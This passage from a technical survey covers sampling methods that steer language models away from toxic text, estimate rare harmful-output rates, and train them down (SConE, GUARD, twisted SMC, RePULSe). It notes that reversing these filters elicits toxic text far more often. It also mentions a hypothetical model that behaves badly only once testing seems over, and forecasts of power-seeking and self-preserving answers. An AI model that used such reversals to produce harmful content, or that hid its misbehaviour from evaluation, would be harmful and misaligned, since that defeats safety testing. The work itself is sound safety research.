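Contrastive learning came closest to the target for reviews, where training used approximate target samples. Distributional policy gradient did best at fitting text to a given ending, where exact samples are easy to get because the program generates 25 tokens and treats the last 10 as the ending. The results therefore support using learned twists mainly when target samples are hard to get, as they are for rare failures. The researchers also tested the methods on toxic stories, where the aim was to find bad outputs.

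### Reductions in undesirable text, and their cost

Lew and colleagues demonstrated SMC steering with examples and reported that it takes about as much computation as beam search. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo*, measured its benefits in writing data-science code, database queries, and descriptions of goals and molecules. Instead of learned twists, their program uses fast checks, such as grammar rules, to choose each token, and slower checks, such as running unfinished code on a test case, to decide which texts to continue.

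SMC let small open models outperform models more than eight times their size, with little added computation. It also outperformed methods that check only finished texts, while using one-fifth to one-tenth as many texts. The methods that performed best also came closest to the target in KL divergence, which supports the idea that better sampling explains the gains.

None of these four tasks involves harmful text, and code may be an unusually favourable case because an unfinished program can already contain an error that no continuation will fix. A sentence can seem harmless until its last word turns it into an insult. *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models via Trust-Region Iterative Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes a similar difficulty in diffusion models, where most partial outputs give little indication of the final reward. Some of these models write text by filling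 in masked tokens over many steps. *Sampling for Quality* (2026) applies reward-guided SMC to ordinary language models without extra training. Both 2026 papers address rewards in general rather than safety.

Ahmed and colleagues measured toxicity directly. Their method, SConE, estimates the twist anew for each likely next token instead of learning the twists in advance. A small auxiliary model drafts a continuation, and a toxicity classifier scores it. SConE uses the classifier's gradient to estimate the scores of similar continuations. From these it estimates the chance that the text will be non-toxic, and multiplies the token's probability by that estimate.

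They tested SConE on Llama-3.2 1B with 400 prompts, half of them toxic, and drew ten continuations of up to 25 tokens for each prompt. The first two results columns give the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation. Perplexity measures how unpredictable the text is to a much larger model, so a higher value usually means less fluent text.

| Method | All prompts | Toxic prompts | Perplexity |
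|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 37.25% | 64.5% | 12.2 |
| Beam search | 17.25% | 31.5% | 8.0 |
| Best-of-N | 2.75% | 4.5% | 15.5 |
| SConE | 0.25% | 0% | 14.9 |

Beam search's low perplexity came from repetitive text, so it isn't a sign of quality. Best-of-N achieved most of the reduction, from 149 prompts to 11, and SConE left only one. Both raised perplexity by about three points. SConE needs much more computation per token than ordinary sampling. With ten candidates for each token, a 25-token text would require 250 drafts and 250 classifier runs.

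The same classifier steered the text and judged it, so any toxic text it systematically missed would have escaped both the steering and the count. The sample is also too small to rule out rare failures. With no failures in 2,000 continuations of toxic prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

When Ahmed and colleagues reversed the goal and asked for toxic text, the advantage of steering grew. Best-of-N produced at least one toxic continuation for 37% of non-toxic prompts, while SConE did so for 88%. Best-of-N can only choose among the texts it draws, and the model rarely wrote toxic text after these prompts. SConE's perplexity across all prompts rose to 23.9, against 14.0 for best-of-N, so the extra toxic text was also less natural. Zhao and colleagues warn that anyone can turn a method for harmless text into one for harmful text by changing a single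 sign.

### Combining training with rejection

Kim and colleagues reduce the cost of rejection sampling by training the proposal first. In their method, GUARD, distributional policy gradient brings the proposal close to the filter, and the program then redraws from it until a text passes. They tested this on two requirements that the original models seldom met:

| Requirement | Original model | Acceptance before | Acceptance after | Draws per text |
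|---|---|---|---|---|
| Include "amazing" | Gemma-2B | 0.23% | 41.6% | 435 → 2.4 |
| End a sad story happily | GPT-2 | 0.5% | 30.6% | 200 → 3.3 |

In the first task, the methods were compared after 800,000 training samples. Each accepted text now takes about 433 fewer draws, so the number of draws avoided matches the number of training samples after about 1,850 accepted texts, not counting the other resources training requires.

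Rejection from an imperfect proposal no longer gives exact samples from the filter. Kim and colleagues prove that the proposal's forward KL from the target splits into two parts:

KL(target‖proposal) = KL(target‖accepted texts) − log(acceptance rate)

The first part is the distortion that remains after rejection, and the second reflects how often samples must be redrawn. In the two-token example, the original model has no distortion after rejection and an acceptance rate of 0.941, so its total is 0.061. Blocking the bad ending gives an acceptance rate of 1 but leaves Y too common, so its total of 0.014 is all distortion. Blocking therefore has the smaller total, but its output is less accurate than the original model's after rejection.

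Kim and colleagues also tried prompting the model to include "amazing" and rejecting texts without it. The accepted texts were much more alike, with an overlap in five-word sequences of 0.156, compared with 0.040 for the trained proposal and 0.032 for the target. The prompted model also tended to put the word near the beginning. The best results came from using the prompt only to supply acceptable texts early in training. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which Khalifa and colleagues had suggested for this kind of correction, converged too slowly to be practical.

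Kim and colleagues point out that plain rejection works, with no training, if the original model passes the check often enough. Learned proposals and twists become worthwhile when acceptable texts are rare, or when a developer reverses the filter to search for rare bad ones.

### What a guarantee covers

Every text GUARD returns is guaranteed to pass the check, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an undesirable text can still get through if the check is wrong about it. They suggest using the method against harmful content and jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions), but their experiments involve only keywords and sentiment. A classifier for harm makes mistakes, unlike a program that tests for the word "amazing".

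Suppose 1% of a model's texts are bad, and the checker misses 10% of the bad texts and wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones. Of 10,000 texts, 10 bad ones and 9,405 good ones pass, so about 0.11% of the accepted texts are bad. More redrawing can't lower this figure, because the program returns the first text that passes. Lowering it requires a better checker or a better model.

Wrong rejections also matter if they are concentrated in particular subjects. Suppose medical advice makes up 10% of the good texts, and the checker wrongly rejects half of it but no other good text. The checker then rejects only 5% of good texts overall, but medical advice falls from 10% of the good texts to 5.3% of those that pass.

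Choosing the highest-scoring text can make a checker's mistakes more common in the output. If one text in 1,000 is nonsense that the reward model scores above everything else, best-of-100 returns such a text about 9.5% of the time. A filter that wrongly accepts the same nonsense returns it about 0.1% of the time, provided that most other texts pass.

The guarantee also applies only while the sampling program is in use. If the developer has left the parameters unchanged, anyone with a copy of the model can run it without the check, and bad outputs will then be as common as before.

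## Finding and counting rare undesirable outputs

If a developer reverses the filter, the target consists of the outputs the filter would remove. Samples from this target show how the model fails, and the target's normalising constant Z measures how often it fails. Both are hard to get when failures are rare. For a single prompt, a developer can search for bad outputs with a proposal that produces more of them. When failures depend on an unusual prompt, the developer also has to search for prompts.

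### The failure probability as a normalising constant

With the reversed filter, the potential φ is 1 for an undesirable output and 0 for an acceptable one. For a given prompt, the normalising constant

Z = Σ p0(y) φ(y)

is the total probability of all undesirable outputs. In the two-token example from the previous section, the calculation becomes:

| First token | Original model | Chance of a bad ending | Product | Target |
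|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.153 |
| Y | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.847 |

The products add up to Z = 0.059, so 5.9% of the model's texts are bad. Y begins 10% of all texts but 85% of the bad ones. The optimal twists are now the probabilities of a bad ending, 0.01 and 0.5.

The fraction of bad outputs in an ordinary sample is an estimate of Z. Its typical relative error is about one divided by the square root of the number of bad outputs found, so an error of 10% requires about 100 bad outputs. If one output in 100,000 is bad, finding 100 takes about ten million draws.

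Importance sampling reduces the number of draws by using a proposal q that fails more often and averaging the weights:

Z = E_q[p0(y) φ(y) / q(y)]

Suppose q always writes a bad ending and begins with X or Y equally often. An X text has a weight of 0.009 / 0.5 = 0.018, a Y text has 0.050 / 0.5 = 0.1, and the average weight is 0.059. If q matched the target exactly, every weight would be 0.059. A proposal that is good for finding bad outputs is therefore also good for counting them, provided it finds all the common kinds.

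### Bounding the failure probability from both sides

A proposal that misses a kind of failure can give a wrong estimate that looks reliable. If q generated only X texts with bad endings, every sample would have a weight of 0.009. The weights wouldn't vary at all, but the estimate would be less than a sixth of the true failure probability.

In their 2024 work on twisted SMC, Zhao and colleagues deal with this by bounding log Z from below and above. The idea is easiest to see with one sample at a time. Since p0(y)φ(y) = Z·target(y), the logarithm of a sample's weight w is

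log w(y) = log Z + log(target(y) / q(y))

Averaging this over samples from the proposal, and then over samples from the target, gives

E_q[log w(y)] = log Z − KL(q‖target)

E_target[log w(y)] = log Z + KL(target‖q)

A KL divergence is never negative, so the average over the proposal's samples is a lower bound on log Z and the average over the target's samples is an upper bound. For the proposal that splits evenly between X and Y, the bounds are −3.16 and −2.56, so Z is between 0.042 and 0.077.

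The upper bound needs exact target samples because texts the proposal misses don't appear in its own samples. In the example where the proposal writes only X texts, an exact target sample would have an 85% chance of beginning with Y. The proposal gives such a text zero probability, so its weight would be infinite. A real language model gives every text some probability, so the weight would be very large but finite, and the gap between the bounds would show that something was wrong.

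Averaging the weights of several texts before taking the logarithm brings the bounds closer together. The lower bound uses K texts from the proposal, while the upper bound uses K − 1 texts from the proposal and one exact sample from the target. With K = 2, the range in the example narrows to 0.050–0.067. In SMC, the program must also keep the exact sample through every round of resampling.

Zhao and colleagues show that the gap between the bounds is at least the sum of the forward and reverse KL divergences between the sampler's output distribution and the target, so a small gap means the samples are nearly exact. The bounds hold on average over many runs, but the estimate from a single run can fall on the wrong side of log Z.

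Exact samples of bad outputs usually come from rejection sampling, so this check works best for failures common enough to find by sampling repeatedly from the original model. For a failure that occurs once in a billion outputs, a developer would usually have only the lower bound.

### Searching for toxic stories

Zhao and colleagues tried this on TinyStories-33M, a small model that writes simple stories. They gave it a harmless opening and counted a story as bad only if a classifier gave it more than a 99% chance of being toxic. Such stories were so rare that rejection sampling could need hundreds of thousands of draws.

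Importance sampling with the original model as the proposal generally found no toxic stories, so its lower bound was useless. Resampling the same model's partial stories with learned twists eventually brought the upper and lower bounds together, but only with many stories in parallel. When the twists also shaped the proposal, the bounds met with orders of magnitude fewer stories. Resampling then made little difference, because the proposal already used the information in the twists.

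The researchers trained these twists with the contrastive method on approximate target samples, and needed exact samples only to check the result. A search can therefore learn to find rare outputs without exact examples.

To compare methods, Zhao and colleagues replaced the strict threshold with a smoother potential, the classifier's probability that a story is toxic. This gives training a signal even when no story crosses the threshold. Lower values are better:

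| Method | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.11 | 1.07 |
| Distributional policy gradient | 1.09 | 1.12 |
| Proximal policy optimization | 0.98 | 1.32 |
| FUDGE | 3.24 | 2.00 |

Each of the three best methods did well on the divergence it minimises. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) minimises reverse KL and had the lowest reverse KL, but its forward KL was clearly higher than that of contrastive twists and distributional policy gradient, which minimise forward KL. PPO's samples were usually good examples of toxic stories, but it gave too little probability to some of the toxic stories that the original model would write, which is the more serious fault in a search.

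The contrastive method does only slightly better than distributional policy gradient. Their forward KLs differ by 0.05, with reported uncertainties of 0.02 and 0.03. FUDGE did poorly on both forward and reverse KL, probably because few of its training examples are toxic.

### Estimating failure rates of chat models

Angell and colleagues build their proposal without training another model. They record a chat model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, on safe and unsafe examples and take the difference between the two averages. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model writes, a technique called activation steering, makes harmful replies more common.

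Strong steering produces many harmful replies, but the original model might never write them. To keep the proposal realistic, the researchers mix the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original model's, and they steer only the beginning of each reply. Once steering stops, both models assign the same probability to each further token, so the reply's weight no longer changes. They choose the steering strength, the mixing proportion and the point where steering stops by estimating which combination has the lowest forward KL divergence from the target.

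For the harmful requests described earlier, 1,000 steered replies per request generally gave the same failure rates as 10,000 ordinary ones. Angell and colleagues claim that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and that 500 are enough to estimate a failure rate of about one in 10,000. With 500 ordinary replies, a developer would have only a 5% chance of seeing such a failure. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and it helped most where these were rarest.

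The comparison leaves out requests for which 10,000 ordinary replies contained no failure, so it tests the method only down to rates of around one in 10,000. Some of the published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹². If steering misses the original model's usual way of failing on such a request, the estimate will probably be too low, and without an exact sample there is no upper bound to reveal the error. The method also requires access to the model's parameters and depends on the classifier that judges the replies.

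Another approach keeps the original model as the proposal and changes only how many continuations each partial text receives. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) adapts this approach from physical simulations. In the two-token example, 1,000 draws give about 900 texts that begin with X and 100 that begin with Y. The program groups the texts by first token and resamples each group to 500. Each X text then represents 0.9 / 500 = 0.0018 of the total probability, and each Y text represents 0.1 / 500 = 0.0002. About 5 of the X texts and 250 of the Y texts end badly, so the estimate is 5 × 0.0018 + 250 × 0.0002 = 0.059.

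The estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the partial texts, but good groups make it less noisy. Liu and colleagues first group the texts by the model's activations, because a classifier's score is not very informative after only a few words. They switch to the classifier's score once the texts are longer.

They compared this method with twisted SMC and Angell and colleagues' method on TinyStories-33M, allowing each 14,336 samples per run. A very large plain sample put the probability of a toxic story at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The figures for plain sampling below follow from that probability, and the others come from repeated runs:

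| Method | Spread of estimates between runs | Runs that found nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |
| Twisted SMC | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 12.5% |
| Steered proposal | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, best version | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9% |

All three methods found toxic stories much more reliably than plain sampling, but counting them was difficult. Even the best weighted ensemble gave estimates whose spread was larger than the probability being estimated, and it reduced the number of samples needed by only about half. The other two methods had a wider spread than plain sampling. These results conflict with the large savings Angell and colleagues report, though they tested other models, and the results may depend on how well Liu and colleagues set up the competing methods.

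Liu and colleagues also rank the methods by how close their average estimates came to the reference probability. But the reference comes from 1,048,576 draws, which would contain only about 13 toxic stories, so it could easily be wrong by a quarter. The reported errors, 1% to 4% for the weighted ensemble and 10.5% for twisted SMC, are therefore too close together to show which method is more accurate.

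The results were clearer in a test that changed the definition of toxicity. The researchers collected samples for a strict definition and reused them to estimate how often the model's stories met a looser one. The reference rate for the looser definition was 2.89 × 10⁻⁴, based on about 300 stories. The weighted ensembles that used activations came within about 2% of it. Twisted SMC and the steered proposal gave estimates about 60% too low because they had concentrated on stories that met the strict definition. A developer who revised the definition of a bad output would have to run these two methods again.

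The test on Llama-3.1-8B is less informative about rare failures. In the three categories that Liu and colleagues report in their main comparison, the model gave harmful replies between 0.25% and 3.8% of the time. Each method used 1,024 draws, and that many ordinary draws would already contain about 27 failures in the category with a 2.6% rate.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* uses Markov chain Monte Carlo to sample from a target distribution based on a judge's scores. Angell and colleagues point out that its experiments measure how readable a small model's stories are, so they don't test whether the method finds harmful replies.

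### Searching for rare prompts

All of these methods start from a given prompt. The overall failure rate also depends on which prompts people send:

overall failure rate = Σ P(x) Z(x)

Here P(x) is the probability of prompt x, and the sum runs over all prompts. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 makes the model fail once in 1,000 replies, and all other prompts make it fail once in a billion. The overall failure rate is about one in a million, and 99.9% of the failures come from the unusual prompts. Even a perfect search for bad outputs to an ordinary prompt would therefore miss almost all of the failures.

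Small changes to a prompt can greatly change the chance of a harmful reply. Angell and colleagues had a separate model reword each of 309 harmful requests 25 times, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, they estimated that Phi-4's chance of giving a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. A test with only the original wording would have missed this risk.

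Testers often look for such prompts by red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model fail. This can produce examples to train against, but it doesn't show how often users will send similar prompts. Jones and colleagues warn that automated searches can find failures too rare to occur in practice, and can miss others because they search the wrong kind of prompt or get stuck before finding the worst one.

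Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, instead estimated the probability that a prompt from a known distribution leads to a particular output. They drew each token of the prompt independently, for example from the words of English text, and estimated how often the model's most probable next token would be a chosen target token. They used models with one, two and four layers and found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion random prompts. The target tokens had probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, and each estimation method could run the model only about 65,000 times.

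Two of the methods use importance sampling over prompts. Token-gradient sampling chooses a word more often if the model's gradients suggest that it would make the target token more likely, and treats each position in the prompt separately. Metropolis–Hastings sampling changes one word at a time and keeps or rejects each change based on the whole prompt, so it can find words that matter only in combination.

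The other two methods, called activation extrapolation, don't need to find a prompt that produces the target. Suppose a failure requires two independent internal conditions, each occurring once in 1,000 prompts. Among 65,000 sampled prompts, about 65 would meet each condition, but probably none would meet both. A program can still estimate the joint probability as one in a million by combining the first part of each sample with the second part of all the others. Quadratic Logit Decomposition does this with two parts of the model's final activations. A simpler baseline, Gaussian Logit Difference, fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

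The table gives the average loss of each method. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. The last row shows the lowest average loss possible from giving the same estimate for every token.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-gradient sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |
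| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Best constant | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Token-gradient sampling did best on the smallest model and Metropolis–Hastings on the larger two, probably because combinations of words matter more in larger models. None of the methods was precise. A loss of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high. The researchers also adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which a developer would not normally have.

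Wu and Hilton remain interested in activation extrapolation because some failures may be impossible to find by search. They give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash of its prompt. Nobody can feasibly find a prompt with a particular hash, but the probability of that hash is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random. A model that behaves badly only when it detects that testing is over could present a similar problem. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is still far from solving this problem, since its accuracy stopped improving with more samples. Its two parts are uncorrelated but not independent.

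The experiments are also very different from chatbot use, because the prompts are strings of independently chosen words and the failures are single tokens, which a developer could block. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* continues this work on trained language models and uses Quadratic Logit Decomposition as one of its baselines. Its method searches among activations instead of prompts, because text is made of separate tokens, which makes standard methods for rare events difficult to apply directly.

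### Forecasting failures after release

Before release, a developer may have a few hundred test prompts that are typical of future use, but not the prompts that people will send. Jones and colleagues estimate the failure probability Z(x) of each test prompt and forecast the worst future prompts from how the highest values grow with the number of prompts.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for many distributions

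log(1 / Q(n)) ≈ C / nᵏ

when n is large. The researchers estimate the constants C and k from the ten highest values in the test. Suppose a test of 1,000 prompts gives Q(100) = 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) = 10⁻⁵. The exponent has shrunk from 6 to 5, and the formula multiplies it by 5/6 again for each further factor of ten. The forecast for the worst of 10,000 prompts is then 10⁻⁴·¹⁷, or about one in 15,000, and for the worst of 100,000 it is about one in 3,000.

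Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models with automatically written requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all test sizes, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the test prompts had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the forecasts based on extreme values.

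In most of these tests, a failure meant one particular harmful sentence. A program can calculate the probability of that sentence in a single run of the model, but this measure ignores every other harmful reply. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 replies to each request and checked them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. This version is more realistic but needs many more samples, and they suggest using importance sampling to reduce that number.

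They also forecast harmful behaviour that no user asks for. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant and measured how often each led the model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. A model's answers to such questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

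The forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Attackers adapt to a model, and users find new uses for it, so this assumption can fail soon after release. Fitting the curve to ten values also makes the forecast sensitive to which prompts happen to be in the test. The experiments cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while a popular chatbot receives billions of messages a day.

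Angell and colleagues combined such forecasts with their own estimates of each request's failure probability. They used 30% of the reworded requests to accurately predict the worst failure probability among the other 70%. This was a much easier test than forecasting the failures of a public release, because they split the requests at random, so rewordings of the same request appeared in both groups, and the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first.

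## Lowering the probability of the bad outputs that were found

Zhao and colleagues presented RePULSe ("Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences") at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025. It finds bad outputs and makes them less likely in the same training run. A second language model generates low-reward outputs, and the training program lowers their probability in the model that people will use. Ordinary reward training continues at the same time.

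### A second loss for bad outputs

RePULSe changes the parameters θ in the direction

E_model[(r(y) − b) ∇θ log pθ(y)] − α E_low[∇θ log pθ(y)]

The first average is over the trained model's own outputs and is the usual REINFORCE gradient. The second is over samples from a low-reward target distribution, which favours bad outputs, and the minus sign makes these samples less probable. The weight α sets how much the second average counts, and α = 0 leaves only ordinary reward training. Zhao and colleagues tried values from 0.003 to 1 and usually got the best results between 0.1 and 0.2. Higher values reduced the average return too much, and lower ones did little to reduce bad outputs.

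Proximal policy optimization could replace REINFORCE, and unlikelihood, an older method for removing marked tokens, could replace the second loss. But unlikelihood multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by p / (1 − p), where p is the token's probability, whereas lowering the log-probability directly adds no such factor. The factor is 1 when p is 0.5 but about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so unlikelihood would barely affect the rarest bad outputs.

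### A target that favours low rewards

The low-reward target is

low(y) = pθ(y) exp(−βr(y)) / Z, where Z = Σ pθ(y) exp(−βr(y))

This target is an exponential tilt with the sign of the reward reversed. It is also based on the model being trained, pθ, instead of the original model p0, so it changes after every update and concentrates on the bad outputs that the model still produces. In a few tests, a target based on p0 worked less well.

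The tilt strength β determines how long a bad output keeps its place in the target as it becomes rarer. The table shows the four-output example at the start of training and again after the probability of D, the undesirable output, has fallen to 0.0001:

| Output | Reward | Model at start | Target, β = 1 | Model later | Later target, β = 1 | Later target, β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.5050 | 0.38 | 0.002 |
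| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.3030 | 0.23 | 0.001 |
| C | 0 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.1919 | 0.39 | 0.012 |
| D | −4 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.986 |

With β = 1, D makes up 53% of the target at first but only 1% later, when most samples would be harmless. With β = 3, D still makes up 99% at that later point. With β = 5, D would make up more than half of the target until its probability fell to about 1 in 2.5 billion. Zhao and colleagues generally got the best results with β between 5 and 30, though the right value depends on the scale of the reward model.

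The second loss lowers the log-probability of every sample, including the good ones in the target. But probabilities must sum to one, so an output becomes rarer only if its share of the target is large enough compared with its share of the model's outputs. If a softmax computes the four probabilities from four separate scores, the second loss changes each score in proportion to the output's probability under the model minus its probability under the target. At the start, with β = 1, these differences are +0.32 for A, +0.19 for B, +0.01 for C and −0.52 for D.

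A short calculation shows what the second loss minimises. Let φ(y) = exp(−βr(y)). Since pθ(y) ∇θ log pθ(y) = ∇θ pθ(y),

E_low[∇θ log pθ(y)] = Σ φ(y) ∇θ pθ(y) / Z = ∇θ log Z

The second loss therefore lowers log Z, while reward training raises the average reward. The logarithm matters most if φ is 1 for bad outputs and 0 for all others, so that Z is the probability of a bad output. Reducing that probability from one in a million to one in ten million then lowers log Z by as much as reducing it from 10% to 1%, but the second reduction changes the average reward 100,000 times as much as the first.

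Zhao and colleagues tried a target of this kind, which keeps only outputs with a reward below a threshold, but it performed worse in their limited tests. They suspect that it gave the proposal too little to learn from. If five samples include no output below the threshold, all their weights are zero and the proposal learns nothing. The exponential gives C a higher weight than A or B, so the proposal can move towards lower rewards before it has produced D. The thresholded target also doesn't distinguish slightly bad outputs from very bad ones if both are below the threshold. But the exponential's Z includes ordinary outputs too, so the pressure to lower D's probability fades once D contributes little to the sum.

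### One training step

The proposal q is a complete language model with its own parameters, which can start as a copy of the trained model. For each batch of prompts, the program works as follows:

1. Draw several outputs for each prompt from the proposal.
2. Give each output the weight pθ(y) exp(−βr(y)) / q(y), and divide the weights for each prompt by their sum.
3. Update the proposal to bring it closer to the low-reward target.
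4. Using the outputs and weights from steps 1 and 2, compute the direction that lowers the weighted log-probabilities under the trained model.
5. Draw new outputs from the trained model, score them, and compute the REINFORCE direction.
6. Add α times the direction from step 4 to the direction from step 5, and update the trained model once.

Suppose the trained model still has its starting probabilities, β = 1 and α = 0.1. The proposal gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.25, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40, and its five draws are A, B, C, D and D. Their weights are 0.74, 0.74, 0.95, 1.36 and 1.36. After division by the sum, the two copies of D have 53% of the total weight, as in the target. The five draws from the trained model are A, A, B, B and C. With the average of the other four rewards as the baseline, each A or B has a weight of 0.25 and C has a weight of −1. Averaging over the five draws, and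 leaving out the penalty for distance from the original model, gives:

| Output | Reward loss | Second loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.100 | −0.014 | +0.086 |
| B | +0.100 | −0.014 | +0.086 |
| C | −0.200 | −0.018 | −0.218 |
| D | 0 | −0.053 | −0.053 |

Reward training didn't sample D, so only the second loss lowers its log-probability directly. The second loss becomes more important as training succeeds. Once D's probability is 0.0001, five draws from the trained model would include it about once in 2,000 tries, while five draws from a proposal that produces D half the time would include it in 97% of tries. Drawing this second set of samples roughly doubles the computation for each step.

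Zhao and colleagues drew only five outputs per prompt for one chat model and four for the other. In such a small group, all the samples may be acceptable, but the program still lowers the log-probability of some output at every step, because the weights for each prompt always add up to 1. With a large β, nearly all the weight can go to a single sample. With β = 10, an output that scores half a point below another has 148 times the other's weight if both have the same ratio of pθ to q.

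The proposal also has to find bad outputs. It starts as a copy of the trained model, so it is initially no better at this than the model itself. Zhao and colleagues expect the search to be harder when the original model is well trained, because the proposal then has few bad samples to learn from. The target also changes as the trained model changes, so the proposal has to keep exploring. They leave better exploration methods to future work.

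### Training the proposal

Penalised reward training would approach the low-reward target if the reward were −r, the KL coefficient were 1/β and the trained model took the place of the original. A developer could therefore train the proposal with ordinary reinforcement learning, which minimises reverse KL. Zhao and colleagues chose forward KL instead, so that the proposal would cover many kinds of bad output. If it misses some kinds, they take up more of the target as training makes the others rare. This gives the proposal another chance to learn them, but it would have to find them from scratch.

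They adapted contrastive twist learning from their earlier work on twisted SMC. There, the twist function was either a small addition to the language model, which limited its capacity, or a second language model, which meant running two models for every generated token. RePULSe needs only the proposal to generate text. The program then runs the trained model once over the finished text to get the probabilities of all its tokens, and it reads off the twists from the difference:

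log ψ(opening + token) = log q(token | opening) − log pθ(token | opening)

Strictly, with a perfect proposal, this is the change in the log twist that the newest token causes. In the two-token example from the previous section, a perfect proposal for bad texts begins with Y 84.7% of the time, compared with 10% for the model, a ratio of 8.47. The proposal then always writes the bad ending, which the model writes half the time, a ratio of 2. The product of these ratios is 16.9, which is the twist of the finished text (1) divided by that of the empty text (0.059).

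With the twists defined in this way, the contrastive update has the same average direction as distributional policy gradient, but the two can behave differently with few samples. If the proposal gives one insult a probability of 0.9, all five draws for a prompt will be that insult 59% of the time. When that happens, each draw gets a weight of 0.2 after division by the sum, no matter how improbable the insult is under the target. Distributional policy gradient then makes the insult more probable, which makes identical draws more likely next time. Zhao and colleagues observed this feedback loop, in which the proposal concentrated too heavily on particular texts.

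The contrastive update subtracts a second average, taken over the distribution that the current twists imply. The program estimates both averages from the same draws, so if all the draws are identical, the averages cancel and the proposal doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues speculate that the second average acts like the baseline in REINFORCE. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues had added such a baseline to distributional policy gradient for a similar reason. The two updates did equally well in the two-token experiment, but the contrastive one did better with chat models.

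Zhao and colleagues also argue that the contrastive update is zero for every sample once the proposal matches the target. By their formulas, this is true only for the first token of a text. For later tokens, the two averages cancel over many samples but usually not within a small group.

### How a baseline made bad outputs more common

Zhao and colleagues originally planned to use REINFORCE for the second loss too, with the average reward of the low-reward samples as the baseline. Suppose four samples score −4 and a fifth scores −3. The average is −3.8, so the first four have a weight of −0.2 and the fifth +0.8. The update makes the fifth sample more probable, although it is a bad output. In practice, the trained model quickly learned to produce outputs that were bad but not the worst.

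In ordinary REINFORCE, the choice of baseline doesn't affect the average gradient. It matters here because the samples come from the low-reward target, and ∇θ log pθ(y) averages to zero only over the model's own samples. A baseline of 3, a typical reward for a good reply, would give the five samples weights of −7, −7, −7, −7 and −6, making them all less probable.

Raising the baseline from −3.8 to 3 subtracts 6.8 from every weight, which is equivalent to adding 6.8 times a plain reduction of each sample's log-probability. Zhao and colleagues therefore kept only the plain reduction, which is simpler. In preliminary tests, the plain reduction did about as well as REINFORCE with the trained model's average reward as the baseline.

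Raising or lowering α during training made little difference, because the finished model's behaviour depended almost entirely on α's final value. Changing β during training didn't help either, and neither did adding an extra penalty for low rewards to the reward loss.

### The equivalent change in the reward

If the trained model serves as its own proposal, RePULSe becomes ordinary reward training with a different reward. The average over the low-reward target can then be written as an average over the model's outputs:

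E_low[∇θ log pθ(y)] = E_model[(exp(−βr(y)) / Z) ∇θ log pθ(y)]

Substituting this into the combined direction gives

E_model[(r(y) − (α/Z) exp(−βr(y)) − b) ∇θ log pθ(y)]

This is REINFORCE with the reward r − (α/Z) exp(−βr). The added penalty hardly affects high-scoring outputs but grows exponentially as r falls. In the four-output example with α = 0.1 and β = 3, it lowers D's reward from −4 to −14 at the start of training, and to about −990 once D's probability has fallen to 0.0001. The penalty grows because Z shrinks as D becomes rarer, but the penalty multiplied by D's probability stays at about 0.1.

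The proposal affects only how the program estimates this average. If Z were known exactly and the program sampled from the trained model, it would push D down with a weight of almost −200 once in 2,000 groups of five, and not at all in the others. If it sampled from a proposal close to the target, it would push D down by about 0.1 almost every time. Because Z is unknown, RePULSe divides the weights by their sum instead, so the total push can't exceed α. If RePULSe used the trained model as the proposal, D would appear in one group in 2,000 and be pushed down by at most 0.1 each time, so the average push would be about 2,000 times too weak.

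As a simple baseline, Zhao and colleagues left out Z, which differs between prompts, and trained with the reward r − α exp(−βr). The penalty for D then stays the same as D becomes rarer, so D has less influence on the average. This baseline worked best with β between 0.3 and 1, far below the values that suited RePULSe. This may be because a larger β would occasionally have produced enormous updates.

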